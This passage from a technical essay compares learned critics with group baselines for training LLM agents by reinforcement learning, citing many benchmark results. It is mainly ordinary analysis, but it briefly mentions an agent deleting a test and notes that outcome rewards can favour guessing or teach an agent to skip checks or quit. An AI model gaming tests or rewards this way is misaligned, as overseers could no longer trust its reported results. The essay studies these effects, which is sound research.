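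Most methods with a critic still wait for each episode to finish. SAO and VAPO use the critic to divide up the credit after the episode ends, which reduces noise but not waiting time. To reduce both, training has to accept the critic's prediction in place of the result, as *Trust the Critic More* does on problems where its critic has been reliable. If a 64-turn repair looks hopeless after 16 turns, stopping there saves 48 turns. But if the critic was wrong, stopping early also loses the result that would have corrected it, and the critic has to learn from finished episodes before anyone can rely on it.

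Sutskever expects value functions to make reinforcement learning more efficient, but thinks the same results are possible without them, "just more slowly". He thinks the more fundamental problem is that models generalise much worse than people do.

### Where could a critic's gain come from?

The main objection to Sutskever's argument is that a critic learns from the same final scores as every other method. Without another source of information about success, it can help only by combining experience from many episodes, reusing old data, or using information already in its weights before training.

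Combining experience across episodes can make value estimates much more precise. Suppose the coding agent tries an unfamiliar command once, which brings it to a situation it has met in 100 earlier episodes, 70 of them successful. This time it fails. An estimate based on that one result would put the situation's value at 0, with a standard error of about 0.46. A critic that recognises the situation would estimate 0.7, with a standard error of about 0.05. The critic needs no extra scores for this, because it applies the 100 old ones to the new action. This works only if the situations are alike.

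Combining experience across tasks may not require a critic, however, because a policy also learns from every task with one set of parameters. *PEARL* (2026) also keeps a memory of decision patterns that recur in failures and successes. It discards failure patterns that also occur in successful episodes and penalises the rest more heavily. The memory covers only recent episodes, because old patterns become less relevant as the policy changes.

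Prior knowledge answers the objection most directly because it adds information that the scores lack. *QLASS* (2025) starts its value model from a pretrained language model for this reason. Even before training on any scores, a model pretrained on a lot of code may rate a deleted test as a bad sign.

Hong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Language Actor-Critic*, measured how well a critic predicts success before training. They prompted the model QwQ-32B to critique an agent's actions in τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, and had another model convert each critique into a probability of success. These predictions had an explained variance of 0.18 on retail tasks and 0.14 on airline tasks. After the critic had trained on 1,280 retail episodes, the figures rose to 0.33 and 0.26, so about half of the trained critic's explained variance was present before training. Some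 of this may come only from recognizing which customers' requests are hard, which would not help evaluate single steps. GenAC's untrained Qwen critic did worse than a constant guess, so not every model starts with useful knowledge.

### ArCHer and stored experience

Old data is hard to reuse because values change with the policy, and an old score reflects the choices of an earlier policy.

Zhou, Zanette and colleagues (2024), in *ArCHer*, used a method from older reinforcement learning that partly avoids this. ArCHer stores every turn of every episode as a state s, a message a, a reward r and the next state s′. It then trains two estimates, one for messages and one for states:

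Q(s, a) → r + γV(s′)

V(s) → average of Q(s, a) over messages the current policy writes in s

The first line uses only a fact about the environment, that this message in this state led to that next state. This is true whichever policy wrote the message. The second line updates the estimate by sampling new messages from the current policy and scoring them with Q, which requires no new episodes. The stored record that the wrong edit leaves a broken file therefore remains useful, while the value of a broken file can rise as the agent learns to repair it.

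The drawback is that Q has to estimate the value of messages that may not appear in the stored data. If some of these estimates are too high, the policy will learn to write those messages. To limit this, ArCHer trains two copies of each value function and uses the lower estimate.

The paper's claim that ArCHer is about 100 times as sample-efficient as PPO comes from the game Twenty Questions, where ArCHer reached an average score of −17 in fewer than 1,000 episodes and PPO needed more than 100,000. But the agent loses a point for each question until it guesses the word, so −17 is close to the worst possible score of −20. In a separate test that used only recorded games, plain imitation reached −16.8. The comparison with PPO also combines two changes. ArCHer reused data from old episodes, which PPO discarded, and it assigned one value to each message instead of working token by token.

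The models and tasks were very small by present standards. The policy was GPT-2, with about 100 million parameters, and the hidden word came from a list of 157. The other tasks were guessing a city, a text-based detective game and WebShop. In a single test with a list of ten words, a 7-billion-parameter policy learned faster than GPT-2, which is encouraging but is weak evidence about software repair.

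Two of the paper's smaller experiments are perhaps more useful today. In the first, learning became unstable when ArCHer kept only the last 48 episodes. Keeping more episodes fixed this, but beyond a certain number, adding more made no difference. In the second, the agent trained only on recorded games. A version that stayed close to the recorded actions scored −14.1, while one that pursued high Q-values without that constraint scored −20, with no new episodes to correct the critic's mistakes.

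The blog post *Are Value Functions Generalizable?* describes a later version of ArCHer that trains agents on live websites. Its critic learns from observed returns instead of the original's bootstrapped targets, which depend on the critic's own predictions. This probably makes the critic more reliable, but it also removes the property that let ArCHer learn from very old data.

### Newer tests of critics on old data

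The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes language-model training as overwhelmingly on-policy, meaning that developers use fresh episodes for a few updates and then discard them. It adds that critics trained on old data "remain unexplored" for language models. ArCHer and a few later papers are exceptions, but such work is rare.

*Digi-Q* (2025) trained a Q-function on stored data from agents that operate Android phones, then trained the policy on the action the Q-function scored highest among several candidates. According to the paper, this improved performance substantially, but with continued training the policy would drift from the stored data, so the Q-function would need to become more robust.

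Hong and colleagues provide the clearest recent test. Their critic writes a short prediction of what will happen after an action. It learns to match a target prediction that combines the actual next state with its own forecast from that state. ArCHer's critic learns similarly, but with numbers instead of text. The model then revises its action using a critique based on the prediction, and the policy learns to produce the revised action. None of this requires fresh episodes, so they compared training only on fresh data with training on batches that were half old data.

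| Model and method | Twenty Questions | τ-bench retail | τ-bench airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, PPO | 17.2% | 31% | 14% |
| 7B, GRPO | 18.4% | 32% | 11% |
| 7B, text critic, fresh data | 26.0% | 42% | 22% |
| 7B, text critic, half old data | 26.4% | 39% | 21% |
| 32B, PPO | 24.0% | 52% | 41% |
| 32B, GRPO | 25.6% | 49% | 39% |
| 32B, text critic, fresh data | 32.1% | 56% | 43% |
| 32B, text critic, half old data | 30.8% | 58% | 41% |

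Replacing half the fresh episodes with old ones lowered the score by at most three percentage points, and in two cases the score rose. This is good evidence that old data can replace some new data with this method. The paper also claims to need up to nine times fewer episodes than GRPO and PPO on τ-bench, because many training systems reject groups with too many failures. That reasoning fits GRPO, but PPO does not need groups, so a factor of two is the safer figure. The saving is only in episodes, since writing predictions, critiques and revisions takes extra tokens.

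The text critic's lead over PPO is harder to attribute to more accurate value estimates, because an ordinary critic that output a number had higher explained variance on retail tasks (0.41 against 0.33). The text critic's advantage seems to come from the alternative actions it suggests, which a single number cannot convey.

Venkatraman and colleagues reuse data more cautiously, training their critic from a store of recent episodes and using each one at most twice. They found that training was also stable with more reuse, but they didn't need it because new episodes arrived fast enough to keep the critic's GPUs busy.

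Reusing old episodes is riskier for the policy than for the value function. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Turn-Level Importance Sampling* (2025) found that ordinary PPO became unstable when agents trained on episodes from older policies. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes some of the instability to extreme advantages from stale episodes, and reports that training needed a tighter clip to stay stable.

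The essay on information in reinforcement learning offers a possible explanation, similar to the one Ahmadian and colleagues gave for dropping the critic. A pretrained model is already finely tuned, so a biased update is more likely to damage it than to damage an agent trained from scratch. The essay also claims that value functions and stored data perform worse than GRPO for language models. The SAO and CompactionRL results contradict this for critics trained on recent episodes, but neither study tested a large store of old episodes.

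Old data can also help without a critic. The method in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) matched or beat GRPO on competition mathematics and code generation with significantly fewer samples. The paper leaves value functions trained on old data to future work. A developer would have to train methods with and without a critic on the same stored episodes to measure how much the critic adds.

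## Choosing between a critic and a group baseline

Several papers have compared critics with group baselines directly, training on fresh episodes. Some found the critic well ahead and others found almost no difference. The answer seems to depend on a few facts about the task and the hardware, which a developer can check before training:

| Question | Favours a group baseline | Favours a critic |
|---|---|---|
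| How many episodes can each update use? | Thousands | Hundreds or fewer |
| How many decisions does an episode hold? | Few | Dozens or more |
| Can the agent repeat a task from the same start? | Yes, cheaply | No, or only at high cost |
| How much do episodes differ in length? | Little | A lot |
| Does the reward change during training? | No | Yes |
| Is there memory for a second model? | No | Yes |
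| Does the grader compare attempts with one another? | Yes | No |

### Episodes per update

The number of episodes per update is the factor with the best evidence. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei et al., November 2026) compared GRPO with PPO over more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. It varied the batch size in fourfold steps, whereas earlier comparisons had each used a single size, such as 128 episodes for SAO and 512 for VAPO.

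All the methods used the same policy objective, so they differed mainly in how they computed advantages. GRPO used up to 16 attempts per task, while PPO used one. PPO's critic had value pretraining and had access to information hidden from the policy, such as the reference solution. The experiments also varied α in the length-dependent λ, where a higher α reduces reliance on the critic's predictions.

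In the mathematics runs, a 3-billion-parameter model wrote answers of up to 4,096 tokens. In the terminal runs, a 4-billion-parameter agent worked for up to 64 turns. The table gives average test scores.

| Task | Episodes per update | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3% | 42.4% | 43.0% | 41.5% |
| Mathematics | 16 | 43.3% | 44.7% | 45.2% | 44.3% |
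| Mathematics | 256 | 46.5% | 46.0% | 47.3% | 47.2% |
| Mathematics | 1,024 | 48.3% | 46.3% | 48.1% | 47.9% |
| Mathematics | 4,096 | 48.1% | 46.9% | 48.2% | 48.1% |
| Terminal | 128 | 29.1% | not tested | 33.8% | 32.0% |
| Terminal | 512 | 32.9% | not tested | 37.5% | 38.8% |
| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9% | not tested | 39.1% | 38.5% |

PPO outperformed GRPO with small batches, but GRPO caught up as batches grew. On the terminal tasks, PPO with 512 episodes per update did as well as GRPO with 2,048. On mathematics, the version of PPO that relied most on its critic (α = 0.1) fell behind GRPO at 1,024 or more episodes per update, while the other two versions stayed level with GRPO.

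Wei and colleagues explain this pattern with two numbers for each method. The alignment c is the cosine of the angle between the method's average update and the true policy gradient, so it is 1 for an update that points in exactly the right direction on average. The noise scale ν is the variance of one episode's update divided by the squared length of the average update. With B episodes in a batch, the expected cosine between the actual update and the true gradient is approximately

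c / √(1 + ν/B)

Suppose GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 4,000, while PPO has c = 0.9 and ν = 2,000. With 128 episodes, the expected cosine is 0.18 for GRPO and 0.22 for PPO, so PPO's update points in a better direction on average despite its bias. With 65,536 episodes, the expected cosine is 0.97 for GRPO and 0.89 for PPO. The two are equal at about 6,500 episodes. Collecting more episodes reduces ν/B, but PPO's expected cosine cannot exceed 0.9.

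These values are illustrative, but 4,000 is close to the noise scale the researchers measured for GRPO on the longest version of HalfCheetah, the simulated running task. The formula predicted the cosines measured there with a median error of 0.003. The researchers did not test it on the language-model runs, where the optimizer also rescales each update and some episodes are out of date.

Training with a critic also took less compute. On the terminal tasks, PPO with α = 0.5 and 128 episodes per update took an estimated 91 GPU-hours, while GRPO with 512 episodes per update needed 342 to reach about the same score. Adding the roughly 50 hours of value pretraining brings PPO's total to about 141 GPU-hours, still less than half of GRPO's.

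PPO may also have led because it trained on more tasks. With 128 episodes per update, PPO trained on 128 different terminal tasks at a time and GRPO on eight. Over 200 updates, GRPO could have seen at most 1,600 of the 14,101 training tasks, or 11%, while PPO sampled enough to cover the whole set. GRPO caught up at 2,048 episodes per update, when it also trained on 128 tasks at a time.

Wei and colleagues checked how group size affects the direction of a single update in mathematics and control tasks, and found that groups of 16 were close to the best size for GRPO. That check can't show the effect of training on a tenth of the tasks instead of all of them. The terminal results also come from only one training run per method and batch size, and their error bars are based on repeated evaluations.

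The critic for the terminal tasks could read the tests used to grade the agent's work. Many developers could give a critic this access, but few do. In mathematics, hiding the reference solution from the critic changed the average test score by at most 0.3 points. The researchers did not repeat this check on the terminal tasks, where seeing the tests might help more.

### Decisions per episode

GRPO needed larger batches when episodes were longer. Wei and colleagues tested episodes of 5, 25 and 200 actions on HalfCheetah and on Pendulum, where the task is to swing up a pole and balance it. As episodes lengthened, GRPO's noise scale rose from 144 to 4,032 on HalfCheetah and from 13 to 533 on Pendulum. On Pendulum, GRPO overtook PPO with α = 0.1 at 4 episodes per update with the shortest episodes, at 256 with the middle length, and at 65,536 with the longest. On the longest version of HalfCheetah,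 PPO with α = 0.5 or 1.5 was still ahead of GRPO at 65,536 episodes per update.

This agrees with *Learning Without Critics?*, where de Oliveira and colleagues found that PPO did much better than GRPO on every control task except the short CartPole. Neither study shows how many decisions a language-model agent must make before a critic becomes worthwhile. GRPO needed larger batches to catch up when training the terminal agent than when training the mathematics model, but the two cases differed in much more than length.

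A critic does not always outperform a group baseline on long tasks. In *ClawGym II*, Song, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model on office and assistant tasks through two existing harnesses, OpenClaw and Claude Code, which run an agent's tools and manage its history. Each update used 256 episodes, made up of one attempt at each of 256 tasks for PPO and eight attempts at each of 32 tasks for GRPO. PPO's critic had value pretraining. After 200 to 400 updates the two methods had "broadly comparable final results", although the randomness of the policy's choices varied less under PPO.

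PPO tied here despite training on eight times as many tasks per update, so task variety alone evidently doesn't put PPO ahead. It is less clear why the critic didn't help, since it did help the terminal agent at similar batch sizes. Song and colleagues used λ = 1, so the critic served only as a baseline, but that setting barely hurt performance in Wei and colleagues' control tasks. The critic may have helped the terminal agent because it had access to the grading tests.

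### Starting without a pretrained critic

SAO depends on a pretrained critic that Z.ai has not released. In *Li2SAO*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested SAO without one. In a version called LiSAO, the critic starts as a copy of the policy with a new output layer and trains alone for only ten updates.

One comparison of GRPO and LiSAO trained 4-billion-parameter models on competition mathematics for 500 updates of 128 episodes each. One model wrote a single answer, and the other could run Python for up to 16 turns. On the AIME competitions of 2024 to 2026, GRPO led on single answers by 9.9 percentage points at update 100 and 11.1 at update 200, but by only 1.7 at update 500. With Python, GRPO led by 6.0 points at update 100, but LiSAO led by 1.4 at update 500, a difference of about one problem out of the 90 in the three competitions.

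Bai and colleagues blame the early gap on the critic. When policy updates began, its explained variance was about −3 on single answers and −5 with Python, so the variance of its prediction errors was about four and six times that of the returns. The advantages were mostly noise until explained variance reached zero, at about update 30 on single answers and 36 with Python.

This account fits the results with Python, where LiSAO's accuracy on the training problems was well behind GRPO's from the start and recovered as the critic improved. It fits the results with single answers less well, because LiSAO kept pace with GRPO for about 50 updates and fell behind only after the critic's explained variance had become positive. Perhaps the critic had by then learned little more than which problems were hard, which would give it no advantage over a group baseline.

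The comparison is also flawed because GRPO used DAPO's clip, while LiSAO used SAO's rule of dropping tokens whose probability had changed too much. In SAO's experiments, GRPO was stable with this rule and collapsed without it. Some of the gap between GRPO and LiSAO could therefore come from the update rule rather than the critic.

### Switching during training

Li²SAO, Bai and colleagues' method, starts with a group baseline and later switches to a critic. In the first phase, it makes eight attempts at each of 16 problems and trains the policy with group-relative advantages. The critic trains on the same episodes but does not yet influence the policy. Its target is the reward minus the group's average reward, so predicting a problem's difficulty does not reduce its error. It also learns to give successful attempts higher values than failed ones.

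Training switches to one attempt at each of 128 problems once the critic passes two tests:

- Its explained variance within groups, measured at the last token, is above 0.2.
- It ranks a success above a failure in more than 65% of pairs.

Both figures are running averages and must stay above their thresholds for ten updates in a row. The switch cannot happen before update 60, and it happens at update 150 even if the critic has failed. In the two mathematics runs, the switch happened at updates 142 and 137.

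| AIME average | GRPO | LiSAO | Li²SAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer, update 100 | 35.1% | 25.2% | 42.5% |
| Single answer, update 500 | 63.6% | 61.9% | 67.0% |
| Python, update 100 | 51.4% | 45.4% | 52.2% |
| Python, update 500 | 61.8% | 63.2% | 64.6% |

Li²SAO has the best score in every row, but the critic can't be responsible for all of its lead. At update 100, Li²SAO was already 7.4 points ahead on single answers, even though the switch had not happened and the policy was still training on group-relative advantages, as in GRPO. That early lead must come from the different update rule or from chance. Continuing Li²SAO's first phase to the end, with the same update rule, would show what the switch adds, but Bai and colleagues compared Li²SAO with ordinary GRPO instead.

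Their readiness tests are also fairly easy to pass, because by the last token the agent has written its answer or seen its tests pass, and the result is much easier to predict than it was halfway through. A critic could pass both readiness tests and still fail to distinguish the coding agent's wrong edit from the repair. Checking predictions at a few earlier points in the episode would be a better test.

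EVPO, described earlier, chooses between the critic and the group average for every prompt at every update, so it can go back to the group average if the critic gets worse, which Li²SAO cannot do. But EVPO has to run a group of attempts at each task throughout training, so it gives up the main practical benefit of a critic, which is needing only one attempt per task.

Bai and colleagues also trained two 30-billion-parameter models to repair software, with up to 300 turns per episode and 256 episodes per update. They evaluated the models on SWE-bench Verified.

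| Method | General model | Coding model |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 21.6% | 49.2% |
| GRPO | 24.6% | 52.8% |
| DAPO | 24.2% | 53.0% |
| GSPO, a group method that clips whole episodes | 25.8% | 53.6% |
| LiSAO | 25.4% | 53.2% |
| Li²SAO | 27.2% | 54.2% |

Li²SAO scores 1.4 points higher than the best group method on the general model (seven of 500 tasks) and 0.6 points higher on the coding model (three tasks). LiSAO did about as well as the group methods even without a pretrained critic, which is mildly encouraging for critics on long tasks.

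### Waiting, memory and changing rewards

Bai and colleagues measured what the wait for slow attempts costs a group baseline, by timing 500 updates on eight GPUs:

| Method | GPUs for training and generation | Single answer | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 4 and 4 | 51.5 hours | 48.7 hours |
| GRPO | 2 and 6 | 36.4 hours | 39.6 hours |
| LiSAO | 4 and 4 | 31.8 hours | 35.5 hours |
| Li²SAO | 4 and 4 | 28.9 hours | 33.1 hours |

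LiSAO was faster than GRPO even though it also had to train a critic. However, moving two GPUs to generation saved GRPO more time than a further switch to LiSAO would have. With that split, GRPO took only 4 to 5 hours longer than LiSAO.

A group baseline is impossible when an agent can attempt each task only once, and a baseline built from other tasks is much noisier. The case for a critic is less clear when the reward changes. SAO's critic adapted to new preferences faster than an average of recent rewards, but a group baseline would also have been up to date, since all its attempts are new. However, a group baseline needs several ratings for each request.

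Memory is probably a weaker reason to avoid a critic than it was in 2024, because VETTA's two-layer critic and SAPO's shared model reduce the memory a critic needs. The evidence that they work comes from short simulated tasks, so either would be risky for a developer training on very long episodes with little memory.

### Recipes published in 2026

Developers of large open models have made different choices. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes two models, one with about a trillion parameters and one with 310 billion, that Xiaomi trained with GRPO on coding, office, design and security tasks. Each update used 1,568 prompts with 16 attempts each, for a total of about 25,000 episodes and 2.7 to 3.7 billion tokens. The larger model's score on DeepSWE, a set of long software tasks, rose from 58.4% to 72.6% during a run that cost $2.6 million.

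That batch is about 12 times the size at which GRPO caught up with PPO on the terminal tasks. Xiaomi's episodes are longer, so GRPO may need more of them, but a critic should still add least in this kind of run. Xiaomi reduced the delays caused by uneven episode lengths by pausing unfinished episodes when a batch was full and resuming them for a later batch.

Xiaomi also assigned credit more finely without a critic. On many coding tasks, a grading agent reads all the attempts in a group and ranks the ones that passed, and higher-ranked solutions get a larger share of the positive advantage. Separate rules give malformed tool calls no credit in successful episodes and a larger penalty in failed ones. Grading took 12.7% of the larger model's training cost. Ranking needs several attempts at the same task, so a developer who grades this way already has a group and saves nothing by giving up the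 group baseline.

*MiMo-V2.6* comes with an open training framework, task environments and a 9-billion-parameter model, intended as a reproducible baseline for agent training. Other researchers could add a critic to this baseline and measure the difference it makes, which Xiaomi's main run does not show.

*Open Pareto-frontier 35B Intelligence for Co-work* (Accio Team, 2026) describes Occamy-1.0, a 35-billion-parameter agent for office work trained with both approaches. An early stage sampled groups of attempts, compared them, and rewarded those that reached the same result in fewer steps. The final stage used SAO, with one attempt per task and a critic. This stage raised the score on Claw-Eval, a set of assistant tasks, from 79.2 to 82.2. The Accio Team found that the critic needed a "relatively long" warm-up and that the reward stayed nearly flat for a while afterward. There was no GRPO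 run of the final stage for comparison.

In a third case, GLM-5.2, the developer moved from GRPO to a critic. Three recipes are too few to tell which approach is more common, and each developer made many other design choices along with this one.

Much less is known about closed laboratories. OpenAI described using a critic for InstructGPT in 2022, but that model wrote single answers for people to rate, so it is weak evidence of how OpenAI trains agents now. Sutskever's account of normal practice did not include a value function, but he gave it the year after he left OpenAI. Outsiders don't know whether Anthropic, OpenAI and Google use critics for their strongest agents, how large their batches are, or whether they tried critics and abandoned them. Their choice would be useful evidence about larger models, because CompactionRL's controlled comparison used a model only about a tenth the size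 of Xiaomi's larger one.

Lambert thinks stable training, throughput and data matter more than the choice between these algorithms. The experiments above mostly support him. Going from 128 to 2,048 episodes per update raised GRPO's terminal score by 9.8 points, while adding a critic at a fixed batch size raised it by at most 5.9. In the software-repair runs, the five training methods finished within 3.0 points of one another on each model, but the two models started 27.6 points apart. However, the choice of algorithm also affects throughput and stability.

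### Short mathematics problems

GRPO is the better choice for a developer training a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with answers of up to 4,096 tokens, where a program can check each final answer. Repeating a problem takes little compute, and large batches are practical. An update with 64 problems and 16 attempts at each would use at most 4.2 million tokens, about as many as 32 software repairs of average length. At this batch size, GRPO matched the best version of PPO in Wei and colleagues' experiments, without needing a critic.

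The choice of problems also matters. Wei and colleagues kept only problems that a similar model solved between one and four times in five attempts. This selection suits GRPO because the attempts in a group then rarely all get the same score, and a much harder set would suit it less.

A critic makes sense if the hardware can handle only about 16 episodes per update. At that size, PPO with α = 0.5 was 1.9 points better than GRPO, and value pretraining took only half a GPU-hour. The pretraining is worth the compute, given how far LiSAO fell behind on single answers. A critic also makes sense for long reasoning, since VAPO and SAO both beat methods without one when the model could write tens of thousands of tokens.

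### A coding agent that runs for hours

Now suppose the developer is training an agent to repair software. An episode averages 131,000 tokens and usually takes about an hour, but one in 20 takes six hours. The cluster can supply 256 episodes for each update.

A critic is the better choice for this agent. With groups of eight, about 34% of groups (1 − 0.95⁸) would contain at least one six-hour episode and couldn't be scored until it finished. With groups of 16, the share would be 56%. The batch is also much smaller than the 2,048 episodes that GRPO needed to catch up on shorter terminal tasks. Reaching that size would take about 268 million tokens per update instead of 34 million.

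The critic still needs good initial training. Value pretraining on the scale used by Wei and colleagues, up to 16,000 episodes, would take this agent about 2.1 billion tokens. That is reasonable if several runs can share the critic. For a single run, it may be better to begin as Li²SAO does, with eight attempts at each of 32 tasks per update. Sixty updates use 15,360 episodes, which train the policy as well as the critic. But slow episodes will delay some groups during this phase.

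Before switching to one attempt per task, the developer should check the critic's explained variance within groups at several points in the episode. After the switch, SAO's setting of α = 1.5 is sensible. The likely gain is modest, as Li²SAO solved 13 more of the 500 SWE-bench tasks than GRPO with the general model and 7 more with the coding model.

Under Li²SAO's rule for its coding runs, training would switch to the critic after 60 updates even if the critic still fails the check. Continuing with groups despite the delays would be safer and would give the critic more time to learn.

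## Effects on errors, wasted steps and consistency

The scores in the SAO, CompactionRL and Li²SAO comparisons are average success rates. People who rely on an agent also care whether it succeeds every time, what it breaks or wastes along the way, and how it copes with its own mistakes. Four measurements cover most of this:

- success on every one of k attempts at the same task
- the share of actions that are invalid, harmful or useless
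- the success rate after an error
- success on tasks unlike those in training

### Success on every attempt

Suppose one agent has an 80% chance of solving any task on each attempt, while another always solves the same 80% of tasks and never solves the rest. Both average 80%, but the first solves a given task four times in a row with probability 0.8⁴, or about 41%, while the second does so on 80% of tasks.

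The usual measure of consistency is pass^k. If n attempts at a task include c successes, the chance that k of those attempts, picked at random, all succeeded is C(c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. *WRIT* (2026) averages this over tasks. For a task with three successes in four attempts, pass^2 is 3/6, or 0.5. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of the k attempts succeeded, so pass@2 for the same task is 1.

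A model that can solve a task may not solve it every time. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. Kimi-K3 solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once but only 17.6% of them every time. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on average success, with 58.3%, but second on success in all 20 attempts, with 46.9%. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), coding agents' scores were two to three times as high when one success in three attempts was enough as when all three attempts had to succeed.

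For a single task, the value at the start is the success rate p, and the chance of k successes in a row is pᵏ. Raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 adds only nine points to average success, but it raises the chance of ten successes in a row from 35% to 90%. This improvement is slow to learn near the end because, at p = 0.99, all attempts succeed in about 92% of groups of eight, and a group baseline gets no signal from those groups. A critic hardly helps, because each success would get an advantage of only +0.01 and the agent would still learn mainly from the rare failures. GRPO may help more because it gives extra weight to nearly mastered tasks.

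Training can also make an agent less consistent on some tasks while its average improves. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) treats a policy as a probability distribution over strategies. If the prompts can be given positive weights so that every strategy has the same weighted total score, training can't change that total, so a gain on one prompt requires a loss on another. This holds however the developer computes the advantages. But a language model's strategy can depend on the prompt, so the condition probably fails where the model can distinguish the tasks.

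*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses paired statistical tests to identify individual tasks that an agent has started or stopped solving on every attempt. The same tests could show whether a critic makes an agent more consistent than a group baseline does, which average scores don't show.

### Wrong steps in successful episodes

*AgenticRag-R1* (2026) argues that outcome rewards amplify the wrong steps in successful episodes. That is true of a single episode. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove that the average goes the other way, as it does for the coding agent's wrong edit. Let q be the share of solutions with sound reasoning, α the chance that a sound solution reaches the right answer, β the same chance for a flawed one, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards.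 In a large group, the average GRPO advantages are

sound: (1 − q)(α − β)/σ

flawed: −q(α − β)/σ

If half of the solutions are sound (q = 0.5), and 90% of sound solutions (α = 0.9) and 30% of flawed ones (β = 0.3) reach the right answer, the average normalized advantage is +0.61 for sound solutions and −0.61 for flawed ones. The flawed solutions that reach the right answer still get +0.82, while the other 70% get −1.22.

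The proof assumes that α is greater than β. If a flaw makes no difference to the answer, α equals β and training doesn't discourage the flaw. If guessing produces the right answer more often than careful work does, training favours guessing. Even a perfect critic has these limits. For example, the value it assigns doesn't fall when the coding agent makes a bad edit that no test can detect.

In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge every step in about 1,000 mathematics solutions by Qwen3-8B. Half of the solutions with right answers contained at least one wrong step.

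| | In solutions with a right answer | In solutions with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct steps | 1,578 | 1,622 |
| Wrong steps | 350 | 1,630 |

With one score per episode, 18% of the wrong steps would get positive credit, compared with 49% of the correct ones. Averaging over episodes relies on this gap to separate wrong steps from correct ones. Part of the gap arises because harder problems produce both more wrong steps and more wrong answers, so it is probably smaller among attempts at the same problem.

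Xie and colleagues then trained with a separate score for each step. A judge model matches checklist items to particular steps, and they add each step's score, relative to the same step in other attempts, to the GRPO advantage. On AIME 2025, the trained model reached the right answer with no wrong step on 14 of 30 problems (46.7%), compared with 10 of 29 (34.5%) for a model trained with one checklist score for the whole solution. This is weak evidence because there were so few problems.

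*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found that training on outcomes did not in general make a model's answers depend more on its written reasoning, or make that reasoning complete enough for a verifier to use. The models could solve many of the tasks without writing reasoning, which is close to the case where α equals β. However, Wen and colleagues found more sound reasoning after training on mathematics problems where the reasoning matters more.

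### Harmless detours

Outcome rewards discourage an unnecessary step only if it lowers the chance of success, for instance by using up a limited number of turns. If the coding agent has a 0.7 chance of success and rereads a file that is already in its context, its chance is still 0.7 afterwards, so the advantage of rereading is zero even with a perfect critic. Giving the whole episode a single score has the same result on average.

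To remove harmless detours, the developer has to give slower successes a lower return, for example by discounting future rewards or subtracting a small penalty for every turn.

| Reward | Rereading the file, compared with moving on |
|---|---|
| Outcome only, γ = 1 | 0 |
| γ = 0.99 per turn | −0.007 |
| Cost of 0.01 per turn | −0.01 |

The wrong edit, at −0.5, is 50 times as bad as the detour, at −0.01 with the step cost. A difference of 0.01 is hard to see in final scores. At a success rate of 0.7, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.46, so measuring the difference with a standard error of 0.005 would take about 17,000 episodes of each kind. An accurate critic removes most of that noise, but its errors from one step to the next must be much smaller than 0.01. Group baselines partly avoid the problem. If all the attempts in a group succeed, their scores differ only because of length,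 and dividing by the standard deviation turns even a tiny difference into a full-sized advantage.

A step penalty that is too high teaches the agent to skip useful checks or give up. If success earns a reward of 1 and running the tests at the end lets the agent catch and fix a bug in 5% of episodes, the tests are worthwhile with a penalty of 0.01 but not with a penalty of 0.1. Even a penalty of 0.01 per turn makes quitting the better choice when the agent has a 0.2 chance of success and 30 turns to go.

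Evidence on how outcome rewards affect episode length is mixed. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026), training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's tool use on competition mathematics from 2.2 to 6.8 turns. *CUA-Gym* (2026) reports that computer-use agents' episodes were 33–45% shorter after training, with no reward for brevity. But those agents learned to make 1.4 to 1.9 tool calls per turn instead of one, so the total number of calls may hardly have changed.

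*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) studies a clear kind of waste called a loop, in which an agent repeats an earlier tool call with the same arguments and gets the same result. Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs on CodeGym, a set of tool-use tasks, and in 57.3% when summaries replaced its older history. The table compares ways of training the model in the setting with summaries.

| Training | Runs with a loop | Success |
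|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 25.1% |
| Preference for actions from successful runs | 34.7% | 25.7% |
| GRPO with a penalty for each repeated call | 15.0% | 24.7% |
| DeLoop | 6.1% | 25.9% |

Training on task success removed some of the loops, and penalising repeats directly removed far more. DeLoop also cut the average run from 15.0 steps to 4.7 while barely changing the success rate, so most of this model's repeats were harmless detours, as defined above. In 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, the success rate rose by about seven points, which suggests that some of their loops had been causing them to fail tasks.

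Across six models, 59.5% of runs with a loop failed, compared with 33.4% of runs without one, but hard tasks may cause both the loops and the failures. Loop rates are also hard to compare between studies. Chen and colleagues count the first repeat, whereas *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) starts counting when an agent takes the same action in the same state for the third time.

### Recovery and new tasks

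The success rate after an error is the value at that point, such as 0.2 after the coding agent's wrong edit. A developer can measure it by running the agent repeatedly from a state saved at that point and counting how often it succeeds.

Studies of trained agents seldom report this number. DeLoop comes close, because it learns from recoveries. It treats a repeated call as a bad example and the first different, non-repeating action later in the same run as a good one, even if the run eventually fails. Imitating only the good examples left loops in 37.7% of runs, so most of the improvement came from contrasting them with the mistakes. Xie and colleagues found that scoring each step reduced repetitive self-correction from 48.1% of answers to 26.5%. The remaining repetitive answers were right 42.5% of the time, up from 24.2%. Neither result shows whether a critic teaches recovery better than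 a group baseline.

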